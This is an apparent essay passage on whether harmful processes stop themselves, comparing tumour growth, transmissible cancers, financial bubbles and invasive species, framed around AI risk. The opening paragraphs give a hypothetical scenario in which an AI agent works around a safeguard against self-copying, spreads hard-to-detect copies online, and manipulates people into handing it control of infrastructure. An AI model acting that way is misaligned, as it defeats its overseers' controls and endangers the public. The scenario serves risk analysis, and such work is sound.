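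Limiting feedback does appear in one fictional scenario, which is meant as an illustration and not a prediction. Developers build an AI agent to improve its own test scores and add a safeguard to stop it from copying itself. The agent treats the safeguard as a bug and works around it, and its copies spread across the internet. People delete the copies they find, which leaves the ones that are hardest to detect. Those copies compete for computing power until online services fail, supply chains collapse and cities lose electricity.

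The blackouts then deprive the agents of computing power, so their growth limits itself. But this happens only after the economy has broken down, and one agent gets round the limit by persuading people to let it organise the repairs. It ends up in control of most of the infrastructure. All the copies have goals, although they share no plan. An incoherent agent might not have managed to take control this way, in which case the blackouts might have ended the process.

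Of the arguments against reassurance, Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of "accumulative" AI risk depends least on AI having goals. She suggests that many smaller harms caused by AI, such as security weaknesses and damage to political and economic institutions, could combine and gradually make society less able to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. None of these harms has to come from a system with a consistent aim, and each might even stop by itself.

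Even if every AI failure is small and ends without help, damage can build up if the failures cause it faster than people can repair it. Suppose a society can repair ten units of damage a month. If separate failures cause eight units a month, the society keeps up. If they cause twelve, it has 120 units of unrepaired damage after five years.

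## Cancers: a limit that lies beyond the death of the host

Researchers have studied tumours closely enough to compare the size at which a tumour would stop growing with the size at which it kills. Many fatal tumours appear to kill their host before they reach the size at which they would stop growing, as the imagined parasites did.

### Why tumours slow down

In a ball of tumour cells, those at the centre get too few nutrients and die. The living cells around them have stopped dividing, and only the outermost cells, which have free access to nutrients, keep multiplying. *Forecasting Individual Patients' Best Time for Surgery in Colon-Rectal Cancer* gives this as one reason tumours in the body don't keep growing exponentially. A ball that becomes ten times as wide has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface, so the growing rim makes up a smaller share of the ball as it grows.

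Researchers often describe the slowdown with the Gompertz equation, named after Benjamin Gompertz, who put forward the underlying formula in 1825 to describe human mortality. Schlicke, Korangath and colleagues (2026), in *Gompertz growth with a shared carrying capacity*, write it as

dT/dt = rT ln(K/T)

Here T is the size of the tumour, dT/dt is its growth rate, r is a constant that sets the pace, and K is the tumour's carrying capacity. Like the bracket in the logistic equation, the natural logarithm, ln, slows growth, but it does so from the first doubling, while the tumour is still tiny.

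Laird (1964), in *Dynamics of Tumour Growth*, fitted Gompertz curves to 19 sets of measurements from mice, rats and rabbits. Nearly all the tumours slowed steadily from the start, whereas bacteria in a flask doubled at full speed until food ran short and then stopped abruptly. Laird concluded that the body was probably resisting the tumour actively, perhaps through the immune system, but she acknowledged that she couldn't identify the resistance from her mathematics. Kimmel, Marzban and colleagues (2026), in *Universal principles of cell population growth follow from local contact inhibition*, have since shown that crowding between cells can also produce a Gompertz curve. We therefore can't tell from the curve's shape whether the limit comes from the tumour or from the body's defences.

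### From one cell to a trillion

If every cell divides and none die, one cell becomes about a billion after 30 doublings and about a trillion after 40. In the breast cancer model in *Consolidated mathematical growth model of the primary tumor and secondary distant metastases*, the tumor is 10 mm across after 30 doublings and 103 mm after 40, and the lethal size is one to ten trillion cells.

*Estimating tumor growth rates in vivo* (Talkington and Durrett, 2014) reports that the oncologist Larry Norton's 1988 model of breast cancer took a tumour to be detectable at 4.8 billion cells and lethal at one trillion, with a limit of 3.1 trillion. The table shows what the Gompertz equation implies if we use that limit and, for illustration, extend the curve back to a single cell.

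| Doublings | Cells | Diameter | Growth rate per cell, compared with the start | New cells per day, compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 mm | 100% | almost none |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 mm | 52% | 0.001% |
| 30 | 1 billion | 10 mm | 28% | 0.7% |
| 32 (detection) | 4.8 billion | 17 mm | 22% | 3% |
| 40 (death) | 1 trillion | 103 mm | 4% | 99% |
| 41.5 (limit) | 3.1 trillion | 146 mm | 0% | 0% |

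By the time the patient dies, the growth rate per cell has fallen by 96 per cent, but the tumour has so many cells that it is adding new ones almost as fast as it ever will. If the patient lived, the tumour would stop growing before it doubled twice more.

The early doublings also give little warning. Laird noted that in animals and people the illness is confined to the last two or three doublings, and seven-eighths of the final tumour appears in the last three. *Model-based inference of metastatic seeding rates in de novo metastatic breast cancer* puts the smallest detectable breast tumour at about ten million cells, a size reached after 23 of its 40 doublings.

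### Checking which size comes first

Norton's figures can't prove that the limit lies beyond the lethal size, because he set the limit above that size so that his modelled tumours would kill. A Gompertz curve approaches its limit without ever reaching it, so a tumour with a limit of exactly one trillion cells, the number Norton treated as lethal, would never quite reach the lethal size. *Quantitative mathematical modeling of clinical brain metastasis dynamics* puts the maximum size of a human tumour at one trillion cells too.

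The stronger evidence comes from patients' survival. Norton fitted his model to records of 250 people with untreated breast cancer, seen between 1805 and 1933, and it matched their survival almost perfectly. If cancers reliably stopped growing at a harmless size, they would not have caused those deaths.

Laird's animals provide a more independent check, because she calculated each tumour's limit from its growth and compared it with the tumour's size when the animal died. Most of the tumours were within one or two doublings of their limit. But one rat died when its tumour weighed 175 grams, almost six doublings short of its calculated limit of 9,600 grams. No rat could carry a tumour that large, and Laird called such limits "biologically meaningless". Most of the rat tumours killed the animal at about 200 to 300 grams, whatever their calculated limit. A rabbit tumour had reached about 95 per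 cent of its calculated limit, and the rabbit still died.

Some researchers doubt that tumours slow down so regularly. According to *New Concepts in Breast Cancer Emerge from Analyzing Clinical Data*, Laird compared her Gompertz curves with exponential curves fitted only to the start of growth. This made exponential growth look worse than if she had fitted it to all the data.

Evidence from people is scarce, because doctors usually treat a tumour soon after they find it. Ocaña-Tienda, Pérez-Beteta and colleagues (2023), in *Growth exponents reflect evolutionary processes and treatment response in brain metastases*, found ten untreated brain metastases (tumours that had spread from elsewhere in the body) with three scans each. They used the equation

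dV/dt = αV^β

in which V is the tumour's volume, α sets the pace and β shows whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. When β is 1, growth is exponential. The median for the untreated tumours was 1.59, which is faster than exponential. At β = 1.5, for example, a tumour that quadruples in volume also doubles its percentage growth rate. Tumours that grew during or after treatment had medians of about 0.65.

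Ocaña-Tienda and colleagues attribute the acceleration to natural selection within the tumour, in which more aggressive cells displace the others. They followed only ten tumours for several months, which is too little to show where growth would end. But Pérez-García, Calvo and colleagues (2020), in *Universal scaling laws rule explosive growth in human cancers*, also found accelerating growth in larger groups of patients with several types of cancer. Human tumours may therefore grow faster at the stage when they most endanger the patient.

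A tumour's total size is also only a rough guide to when it kills. Schlicke and colleagues note that metastases account for nine in ten cancer deaths. In their mouse experiments, the original tumour and its metastases grew as though they shared a single carrying capacity, which helps explain why metastases sometimes grow faster after surgery. If an original tumour of 8 cubic centimetres and a metastasis of 1 share a capacity of 10, the metastasis grows in proportion to ln(10/9), or 0.105. Removing the original tumour raises this to ln(10/1), or 2.303, so the metastasis grows about 22 times as fast. Similarly, the donkey cull left more food for the survivors. The faster growth isn't an argument against surgery, because a tumour left in place can keep growing and spreading.

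### Tumours that stop early

The best evidence for the reassuring view comes from small tumours that never cause trouble. *Global Trends of Latent Prostate Cancer in Autopsy Studies* cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies, which estimated that 5 per cent of men under 30 and 59 per cent of men over 79 had prostate cancer discovered only after death. Far fewer men die of the disease, so most of these tumours must be harmless during a normal lifetime. Small thyroid cancers can be common too. In one 1975 study listed in *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis*, pathologists found them in 27 per cent of the men they examined in Japan but under 4 per cent of those in Poland.

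An autopsy shows only one moment, so it can't distinguish a tumour that has stopped growing from one that is growing slowly. The prostate studies, including the 33 reviewed in *Low-risk prostate lesions*, also cover men who weren't known to have the disease, so they largely miss the most dangerous tumours. They don't show whether the tumour or the body's defences set the limit. In a man of 85, the tumour may stop growing only because he dies of something else first.

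Repeated observations are more informative. Talkington and Durrett describe a breast-screening programme in which doctors found 32 tumours that were, in retrospect, visible on an earlier mammogram. Nine had not grown between the two images. Laird cites an estimate that perhaps a third to a half of very early cervical cancers never invade deeper tissue. Many tumours seem to stop or pause while they are small, but neither finding shows why.

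The cause is easier to see in neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of immature nerve cells. In some infants it disappears without treatment, even after it has spread to the liver and skin. Screening programmes in Quebec and Germany found many extra cases in infants but did not reduce deaths, which suggests that many of those tumours would have disappeared on their own. A leading explanation is that the tumour cells belong to a tissue that is still developing, and that they eventually mature or die as normal cells of that kind do. If so, the limit comes mainly from the tumour cells, although the immune system may contribute. This limit is far less reliable in older children, in whom widespread neuroblastoma is often fatal.

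A diagnosed cancer very rarely disappears by itself. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) gives the frequency of spontaneous regression in people as one in 60,000 to 100,000 cancer patients. The true capacity for regression could be higher, because treatment hides what would have happened without it, as Bigelow saw with other grave illnesses, and because tumours that vanish before anyone notices them aren't counted. Doctors often attribute the limit in these cases to the immune system, partly because some regressions have followed severe infections.

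Harmless tumours can be common while regressions are rare, since the tumours that doctors diagnose because a patient is ill have already got past whatever stopped the others. Such a patient can therefore predict little from the fact that most small tumours stay harmless.

### Cells that cheat on the tumour

The mathematical biologist John Nagy proposed a way a tumour might destroy itself. A growing tumour needs new blood vessels, and its cells release chemical signals that attract them. Making these signals takes resources that a cell could otherwise use to divide. A mutant cell that stops making them can still use the blood supply its neighbours attract, so it multiplies faster than they do. As its descendants take over, the blood supply fails and part or all of the tumour dies. Nagy called the growth these cells form a hypertumour, because it lives on the tumour much as the tumour lives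 on the body.

Here the limit comes entirely from the tumour. The hypothesis might also help explain why whales don't get far more cancer than mice, even though they have many more cells that could turn cancerous. A tumour has to grow larger to kill a larger animal, which gives cheats more time to appear. Laird's mice with tumours in the abdominal fluid died with roughly a billion tumour cells, and Norton's patients with a trillion, so a human tumour doubles about ten more times before it kills.

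Hypertumours remain largely theoretical, however, and the growth of human brain metastases gives reason for doubt. Competition between cells in those tumours appears to favour lines that make the whole tumour grow faster. Selection can favour cheats that weaken a tumour or aggressive cells that strengthen it, and nothing ensures that the cheats will win before the patient dies.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

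A few cancers can outlive their host because their living cells can pass from one animal to another. *Complex associations between cancer progression and immune gene expression* (Raven, Klaassen and colleagues, 2024) counts eleven such transmissible cancers, found in dogs, Tasmanian devils, and bivalves (shellfish such as clams and mussels).

The canine transmissible venereal tumour spreads mainly when dogs mate. Its cells descend from those of a single animal, and geneticists' estimates of when that animal lived range from about 4,000 to 11,000 years ago. The tumour now affects dogs on every inhabited continent. A dog's immune system can sometimes clear it, and it seldom kills. An infected dog can therefore live long enough to pass on the cancer, which can then survive in the new dog after the first one dies.

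Tasmanian devils have fared much worse. These carnivorous marsupials, which live wild only on the Australian island of Tasmania, often bite each other when they mate or compete for food. The bites transmit devil facial tumour disease, which kills nearly every animal that catches it. Biologists first documented the disease in 1996, but genetic evidence suggests that it arose in a single female between 1982 and 1991. It has since spread across most of the island. Raven and colleagues report that the total population has fallen by 68 per cent, and by 82 per cent locally. Storfer and colleagues discuss nine infected sites where the population fell by an average of 77 per cent.

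With fewer devils, feral cats have become more numerous, and southern brown bandicoots, small native marsupials, have declined. A second transmissible cancer arose in a male devil between 2009 and 2012. It still has a small range, and nobody yet knows how serious a threat it poses.

### Whether devils and their tumour are reaching coexistence

Early models predicted that the disease would drive devils extinct, but devils still live throughout their range. Storfer and colleagues give several reasons. The disease develops slowly, so infected females can often breed once more before they die. Sick devils have less contact with others, and females occupy smaller home ranges after the population has fallen. Both changes reduce the number of bites that spread the tumour.

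Devils also appear to be evolving. Biologists have found signs of natural selection in their genes, and a growing number of wild devils whose tumours regressed without treatment. Storfer and colleagues compared eight of these cases with seven in which the tumour kept growing. Some of the differences were in parts of the devils' genomes linked to immunity and cancer risk. Another was a tumour mutation near a gene that made tumour cells grow more slowly in the laboratory when researchers increased its activity. Changes in both the devils and the tumour therefore seem to limit the disease.

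Researchers disagree about how far this has gone. Patton and colleagues (2020) used tumour genomes to estimate how many other devils each infected devil infects. For two lineages of the tumour, the estimate rose to about 3.5 and then fell to about one, the level at which the disease neither grows nor shrinks. They concluded that the tumour was becoming endemic, meaning that it would persist at a stable level. In *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024) argued that the study had misidentified mutations and used flawed methods, leaving its conclusions unsupported.

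Storfer and colleagues accept that the 2020 study overestimated the mutation rate, but report that a new analysis, which included the critics' data, still shows the fall to about one. Storfer also worked on the original study, so confirmation from an independent team would carry more weight. Even if the fall is real, it need not mean that devils have become resistant. The number could fall because so many devils have died that the survivors meet fewer others.

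Simulations suggest that devils are more likely to survive than to die out. In an earlier model, which ran for 50 devil generations, or about 100 years, the tumour died out and devils survived in 57 per cent of runs. Both survived in 22 per cent, and devils died out in 21 per cent. A newer model, which includes evolution, gives devils a 77 per cent chance of surviving and a 50 per cent chance of coexisting with the tumour. Devils survived in 79 per cent of the earlier model's runs, with or without the tumour, so the newer figure may not be the improvement on 57 per cent that Storfer and colleagues present it as. If the newer figure also includes survival alongside the tumour, the models differ mainly in how often the tumour survives too, and in both, devils die out in more than a fifth of runs.

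Extinction therefore looks unlikely but far from impossible. In the newer model, devils that coexist with the tumour recover to about 60 per cent of their former numbers. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* adds that nobody knows whether the species can persist at much lower densities, and that habitat loss and traffic add to the threat.

### One host and many

When an ordinary cancer kills a patient, the tumour dies too and nobody else catches it. Every such tumour therefore ends without destroying humanity, but only after it has killed the person who had it.

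Some devils survived the disease, and those with more resistant genes could leave more offspring, so the population could become more resistant. A single patient can't acquire resistance this way, because selection among people works through some of them dying. Even among the devils, this adaptation has required an enormous number of deaths.

Humanity resembles the devils when an AI failure harms one company or city at a time. The others can see what happened and change their behaviour much faster than devils can evolve. But when the damage is to something everyone depends on, humanity is more like the single patient, because human civilisation has no second population that could replace it. Conservationists created one for the devils by breeding healthy animals in zoos and establishing another population on Maria Island, off the Tasmanian coast, in case the wild ones died out.

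## Financial bubbles: what remains after the burst

When a tumour kills a patient, it dies too, but that does not help the patient. Economies nearly always survive their bubbles, so we can examine them afterwards to see whether the harm ended when the bubble did.

In a bubble, the price of an asset such as shares or houses rises far above its fundamental value, which is the value its future income would justify. Nobody can observe fundamental value directly, so economists often disagree about whether a boom is a bubble until the price collapses.

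### Running out of buyers

Many people who buy during a bubble expect to sell at a higher price. Their purchases push the price up, which attracts more buyers. If they borrow to buy, the higher price also makes the asset look like better security for a loan, so banks lend more. The price can keep rising only while newcomers and lenders supply more money, and they eventually run short. When the price stops rising, people who held the asset only for its rise have a reason to sell. They can all see the price fall, so they tend to sell at the same time.

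*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) describes a mathematical model in which well-informed investors let a bubble keep growing, even though together they have enough money to stop it.

In the model, share prices grow at a rate g. At first the economy's prospects justify this, but at some unknown moment the fundamental value starts growing at a lower rate, r. Enthusiasts keep buying because they think the fast growth will last. Informed traders discover the truth one after another, and none of them knows how many others found out first. The bubble bursts once they have sold more than the enthusiasts can absorb. If s is the number of years since the price left its fundamental value, the bubble's share of the price is

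1 − e^(−(g − r)s)

If an asset's price grows at 20 per cent a year and its fundamental value at 5 per cent, both compounded continuously, the bubble makes up 14 per cent of the price after one year, 26 per cent after two and 45 per cent after four. A later correction therefore requires a larger fall in price.

After two years, an informed trader who holds her shares for another month earns about 1.25 per cent more than she would elsewhere, but she loses about 26 per cent if the bubble bursts. Waiting pays as long as she puts the chance of a burst that month below about 5 per cent. If she thinks few others have noticed the bubble, she will wait, and the others who have noticed it will reason the same way. Investors' freedom to sell delays the burst here because each of them plans to sell later, even though that freedom seems to make a bubble fragile.

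If the informed traders learn of the bubble at times spread over a long enough period, their selling never bursts it, even after they all know. It ends only for an outside reason, when it reaches a maximum size that Abreu and Brunnermeier build into the model. If the traders learn of it closer together, their selling ends it sooner, though still after a substantial delay. Minor news can set off the crash because it lets them all sell at the same time.

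The dot-com bubble of the late 1990s hurt investors who bought internet shares and also investors who avoided them. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued but held them too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, and he resigned in April 2000. The Tiger fund stayed out and closed because its returns lagged behind those of funds that had bought in.

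Governments have also ended bubbles. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) describes research by Goetzmann and others on the London share boom of 1720, which included the South Sea Bubble. They found that insurance shares crashed after the government began enforcing the Bubble Act, a law against unauthorised companies, and that the crash then spread to the large trading companies and to the Netherlands. Buyers might have run out soon anyway, but we can't tell from this case.

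### How often booms burst

People seldom call a boom a bubble unless it bursts, so "bubbles always burst" is almost true by definition. To test whether steep price rises reverse, researchers have to select the booms before checking what happened to each.

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) studied sharp price rises in American industries from 1928 to 2012. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases the shares crashed, defined as a fall of at least 40 per cent from a peak within the next two years.

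Goetzmann studied about 40 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014. He counted a boom as reversed if the market stood at half its value or less when he checked it later.

| Boom | Number of booms | Definition of a crash | Share that crashed | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industry up 100% in two years | 40 | Fall of 40% within two years | 53% | 14% |
| US industry up 150% in two years | 15 | Same | 80% | 14% |
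| Industry sector outside the US up 100% in two years | 107 | Same | 50% | 24% |
| National market up 100% in one year | 72 | Half its value or less after five years | 15% | 6% |
| National market up 100% in three years | 451 | Same | 10% | 6% |

A boom therefore makes a crash more likely by both measures, but the frequencies are far apart, partly because a single industry can collapse while the rest of the market does not. The definitions also differ. In Goetzmann's figures, Argentina's market doubled in 1978, more than tripled the next year and had lost 84 per cent of that higher value by 1982. Five years after the 1978 boom, the market stood at 79 per cent of its 1978 level, so the collapse counts as a reversal only of the 1979 boom, when it is measured from a higher starting level.

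Lists of famous bubbles leave out booms in which prices kept rising. American health shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by over 65 per cent a year for three more years. Of the 72 national markets that doubled in one year, 19 had at least doubled again five years later, and 11 had halved. Unlike the anthropic shadow, this bias is easy to correct, because the price records include the booms that the lists omit.

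The claim that booms burst also needs a deadline. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution, doubled in price in 1602 and did not return to their old level until 1683. Someone who called that a bubble in 1603 would eventually have been right, but the prediction would have been of little use to an investor. Greenwood and colleagues chose a two-year limit partly so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim to be right when it burst in 2000.

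The 40 cases are not all independent, since four belong to the dot-com boom and several others to the boom that ended in 1929. A boom that never crashed is also not evidence against the idea that harmful processes end, because the higher prices may have been justified. The counts do show that a steep rise alone is little help in predicting whether or when prices will fall, except perhaps after the very steepest rises.

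### Buying with borrowed money

Suppose a family buys a $300,000 house with $30,000 of savings and a $270,000 loan, and the price falls by 30 per cent. The house is now worth $210,000. The family has lost its savings and owes $60,000 more than the house is worth. If it had bought the house without a loan, it would have lost $90,000 but owed nothing.

The indebted family may cut its spending for years to repay the loan, so shops and their workers lose income. If the family stops paying, the bank takes part of the loss. Banks also depend on borrowed money, so a bank with $5 of its own money for every $100 it has lent is insolvent once more than 5 per cent of that lending is lost. It may have to sell assets quickly to raise cash, which lowers their price and weakens other banks that hold the same kinds of assets.

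In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) measured how debt affects the aftermath of bubbles, using data from 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2013. They counted a bubble when prices rose well above their long-run trend and then fell by more than 15 per cent within three years. Because this definition requires a fall, their data can't show how often booms burst, only what followed. They tracked output per person for five years after each recession began and compared recessions that followed a bubble with those that did not. They also separated the bubbles by whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than its historical average.

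In a recession with no bubble before it, output per person was about 7 per cent above its previous peak after five years. The table shows how far economies fell short of that path when a bubble came before the recession.

| Bubble before the recession | Shortfall after five years, 1870–2013 | Shortfall after five years, 1948–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, slow growth in lending | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
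| Shares, fast growth in lending | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Housing, slow growth in lending | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Housing, fast growth in lending | 8.5 points | 7.5 points |

The shortfalls after share bubbles since 1948 are too small to distinguish from zero. After a housing bubble with fast growth in lending, output per person was typically still below its old peak five years later.

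Recessions that followed housing bubbles also involved financial crises more often. In these countries since the Second World War, 14 of the 25 recessions that followed a housing bubble, with or without a share bubble, involved a financial crisis, compared with seven of the 37 that followed a share bubble alone.

Fast lending could be a sign of some other weakness that did the damage. Jordà and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for earlier growth, investment, inflation, interest rates and foreign borrowing, and debt still made a difference. The pattern also remained when they left out the years after 2006, so it doesn't depend on the most recent crisis. But housing bubbles are rare, and the 8.5-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. *When Credit Bites Back* (2011), an earlier study by the same economists, supports the general finding.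 In more than 200 recessions in 14 countries, recoveries were slower when borrowing had grown more in the preceding boom.

### Two falls of similar size

US share prices fell sharply after 2000, and house prices fell sharply a few years later. Ben Bernanke, then head of the Federal Reserve, compared the two falls in an April 2012 speech, which the Bank for International Settlements reprinted. The table adds the official recession dates and unemployment rates.

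| | Dot-com shares | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Paper wealth lost | More than $8 trillion | Nearly $7 trillion |
| US recession | 8 months (2001) | 18 months (2007–2009) |
| Highest US unemployment rate afterwards | 6.3% | 10.0% |

Paper wealth is what people's assets are worth at current prices. Slightly more of it disappeared in the first fall, but the second, in house prices, led to the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Much of the housing loss came after September 2008, and Bernanke thought that part was mostly a result of the crisis. So when the crisis was at its worst, the loss on houses was even smaller than the figure in the table.

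According to Bernanke, the dot-com losses were spread across many kinds of investor, while the housing losses fell heavily on banks and other financial firms with large debts. Some of these firms had to sell assets at very low prices, which made others doubt whether the firms could pay their debts. Gulino and Mullan (2012) reported from the speech that he thought the trouble in housing, unlike the dot-com fall, had interacted with deeper weaknesses in the financial system.

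In lecture slides on bubbles, Brunnermeier put subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit records, at only 4 per cent of the US mortgage market. Anyone who predicted the damage that followed from the amount of subprime lending, or even from the fall in house prices, would have greatly underestimated it.

These are only two cases, and they differed in other ways. For example, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in 2001, which also helped keep that recession milder. But the comparison is consistent with the longer record that Jordà and colleagues assembled.

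### What the 2008 rescue stopped

The housing bubble and the panic that followed were separate processes. Limiting feedback ended the bubble as it ran short of buyers and credit, and house prices had started to fall well before the worst of the crisis. Falling prices then set off a panic, in which lenders withdrew money from financial firms, fearing that other lenders would do so first. Even a sound firm can fail this way if it can't sell its assets fast enough. Most of the harm to the wider economy came after the bubble had ended.

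During the panic, governments and central banks lent to firms that nobody else would lend to, and the US government put public money into banks. Crutsinger (2012) reports in *Bernanke says financial crisis exposed vulnerabilities* that the Federal Reserve also bought more than $2 trillion of bonds to lower long-term interest rates and encourage borrowing. Bernanke (2018) notes that panics have happened for hundreds of years and that the response drew partly on Walter Bagehot, a 19th-century writer who advised central banks to lend freely in a panic.

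The panic ended, but as with Bigelow's treated patients, we can't tell what would have happened without help. The weakest firms might have failed and the rest survived, or far more of the banking system might have collapsed. The 2008 crisis is therefore good evidence that a housing bubble can end itself but weak evidence that a financial panic can.

The banking crises of the early 1930s are the nearest American comparison, because the authorities did much less at first. Banks failed in waves for more than two years, and output fell by about a quarter. In March 1933 the government finally intervened, closing every bank and then reopening those it judged sound. Other policies made the slump worse, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the lack of a rescue. Still, the episode gives little reason to think that a large panic stops early if left alone.

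### What economies got back

Defenders of the reassuring view can reply that economies recovered, even from the 1930s. This is a strong reply, because their claim is about irreversible harm to the whole host, and no bubble in these records destroyed a modern economy. Shareholders at some point lost everything in six of the national markets in Goetzmann's data, including Russia and China, but he recorded those losses because the shares had been expropriated, not because a boom had burst. Judged by irreversible harm, bubbles look far less dangerous than tumours, although many of the economies had a central bank to help them recover.

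Recovery usually means that output has returned to its old level or started growing again. Even if the economy later catches up completely, that doesn't replace what people failed to produce in the meantime. In the data from Jordà and colleagues, the shortfalls over the five years after a housing bubble with fast lending add up to about 29 per cent of a year's output per person, or three and a half months' worth. After a share bubble with slow lending, they add up to about 11 per cent.

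Japanese land in 2012 was worth about half what it had been in 1991, but if the 1991 price was far too high, a return to it would be no improvement. The fall even helped people who wanted to buy a first home. The lasting losses were the income and homes that people lost along the way. A worker who was unemployed for two years may find a job in the third but does not recover the missing wages, and a family that lost its house to the bank does not get it back when prices rise.

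## Population booms: how often they crash and what they leave

People who manage lakes, forests and islands have to decide whether to wait for a harmful process to stop itself. Ecologists call a species invasive when people have brought it somewhere new and it spreads there and does harm. Some invasive populations boom and then bust, meaning that they fall quickly and steeply and then stay low. If most of them did, managers could wait instead of spending money to control them.

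### Whether to wait for the bust

*Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) reports that busts have been "offered as a reason not to manage troublesome invaders". The idea appears in popular books, and an overwhelming majority of respondents to a Dutch survey believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion.

Ecologists disagree about how often booming populations crash. Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, looked for introduced populations that had fallen by at least 90 per cent in less than 30 years. They concluded that spontaneous crashes were "a minor phenomenon in invasion biology". Competitors introduced later probably caused several of the crashes that looked spontaneous. Simberloff and Gibbons would count on a crash only for the few species known to crash repeatedly, and they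 warned that an invader may do lasting damage before it crashes.

In *Severe and rapid population declines in exotic birds*, Aagaard and Lockwood (2016) studied 68 populations of introduced birds in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami, 44 of which had declined at some point. They counted a decline as a collapse only if numbers fell by at least 90 per cent within ten years and stayed low for at least three. They concluded that severe, rapid and lasting declines may be common among introduced species. Biologists have also seen collapses or large declines in nearly all the major invasive ants.

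The disagreement is partly about what to count. Simberloff and Gibbons wanted to know whether a crash was spontaneous, whereas a series of bird counts shows that a population fell but not why. A manager deciding whether to wait also needs to know the cause.

Long records of population booms are scarce. Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on booms and busts in introduced species, and of the 54 with a known study length, 22 covered ten years or less. In a record that short, a bust can look like a dip in a population that repeatedly rises and falls. Low numbers can also be temporary. In Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, an invasive crustacean called the spiny water flea was scarce until a change in conditions set off an outbreak.

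### How a steady population can seem to crash

Most ecologists who measure a bust compare the highest count with a later low one. Strayer and colleagues tested this method on simulated populations, adding random variation like that caused by weather and counting errors in the field. The method often produced a false bust in populations that had grown to a ceiling and stayed there.

Suppose a population stays at 1,000 for ten years, but the yearly counts are 1,050, 820, 1,390, 960, 1,130, 640, 1,040, 910, 1,180 and 880. The highest count is probably one that chance pushed up, and the lowest is probably one that chance pushed down. Anyone who compares the two adds both errors together:

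| Comparison | Apparent fall |
|---|---|
| Highest count with the lowest later count | 54% |
| The same, after averaging each run of three years | 26% |
| Average of the first five years with average of the last five | 13% |
| True change | 0% |

Averaging reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the simulations, the error was largest when the counts varied most and the true decline was small. Strayer and colleagues think some published busts are probably exaggerated or did not happen. Random variation is less likely to produce a 90 per cent fall that lasts three years, so the definition Aagaard and Lockwood used offers some protection against such false busts.

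A statistical test for lasting shifts in the average did better in the simulations and produced few false alarms. But it typically detected a real bust four or five years after the bust began, so a manager may have to wait years for proof that an invader is declining.

### Why populations fall

Some invasive species end their own booms. Smooth cordgrass in the Yangtze estuary spread for five years and then declined, because the plants trapped so much sediment that the tide covered them for less of the day. Invasive earthworms in north-eastern North America may decline once they have eaten the built-up leaf litter on the forest floor. In Iceland, Nootka lupins add nitrogen to the soil until it suits cow parsley, which can then replace them. Cow parsley is also an introduced plant, so this doesn't bring back the plants that grew there before the lupins.

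Enemies can also catch up with an invader. Many species arrive without the predators, parasites and diseases that kept their numbers down at home. Over time some of those enemies follow, or native animals become better at eating the newcomer.

Other busts have little to do with how large the invader's population has grown. The climate may change, or a forest may grow back over the disturbed ground that a weed needs. A population descended from a few founders may lack the genetic variety to survive a new disease. Delays in the feedback that limits growth can also produce a boom and bust without any change in the surroundings.

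People cause some busts by trapping, poisoning, fishing or releasing a predator. In the papers that Strayer and colleagues reviewed, researchers had documented human control in a larger share of cases than the other causes they proposed. These busts don't show that the invader would have disappeared on its own. Control can also fail, as it did in Yellowstone Lake, where fifteen years of fishing didn't produce a bust in the introduced lake trout.

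Only 16 of the 56 papers demonstrated a cause, and another 35 suggested one. Strayer and colleagues accept that some invaders boom and bust, but call it "particularly unwise" to do nothing on the assumption that a harmful species will soon go away.

### Mussels that die faster without becoming fewer

Zebra mussels are small freshwater shellfish that have invaded many North American rivers and lakes. In the Hudson River in New York, their yearly death rate rose from 46 per cent to more than 99 per cent over the first 20 years of the invasion, partly because native blue crabs were eating more of them. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young mussels settled each year to replace the dead.

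This takes less extra breeding than one might expect. If 46 per cent of a million mussels die in a year, 460,000 young will keep the population level. If 99 per cent die, it takes 990,000, just over twice as many. For an animal that releases huge numbers of eggs, doubling the number that survive is a modest change.

The harm did shrink, however. Zebra mussels had sharply reduced the river's zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in the water, but the zooplankton later recovered. Strayer and colleagues think this happened because the mussels apparently became smaller as fewer of them lived long. The case partly supports the reassuring view, which is about damage, even though the mussels are as numerous as before.

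Elsewhere, zebra mussel populations have crashed and the damage has increased. The related quagga mussel spreads more slowly but usually outcompetes the zebra mussel, often displacing it a few years after arriving. In much of the Great Lakes, quagga mussels have replaced zebra mussels and become far more numerous than zebra mussels ever were, with larger effects on the rest of the ecosystem. A study that tracked only zebra mussels would record the end of the boom but miss the greater damage that followed.

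### St. Matthew Island

The best-known crash happened on St. Matthew, a remote 332-square-kilometre island in the Bering Sea. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 young reindeer there as emergency food for the 19 men at a radio navigation station. The men soon left without eating any. The reindeer had no predators, and thick mats of lichen, their favourite winter food, covered much of the low ground.

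The biologist David Klein visited the island in 1957, 1963 and 1966. Klein (1968), in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, describes what he found:

| Year | Reindeer | Condition of the herd and its food |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | Lichen untouched |
| 1957 | 1,350 | Reindeer fat and healthy; lichen badly worn in the main wintering areas |
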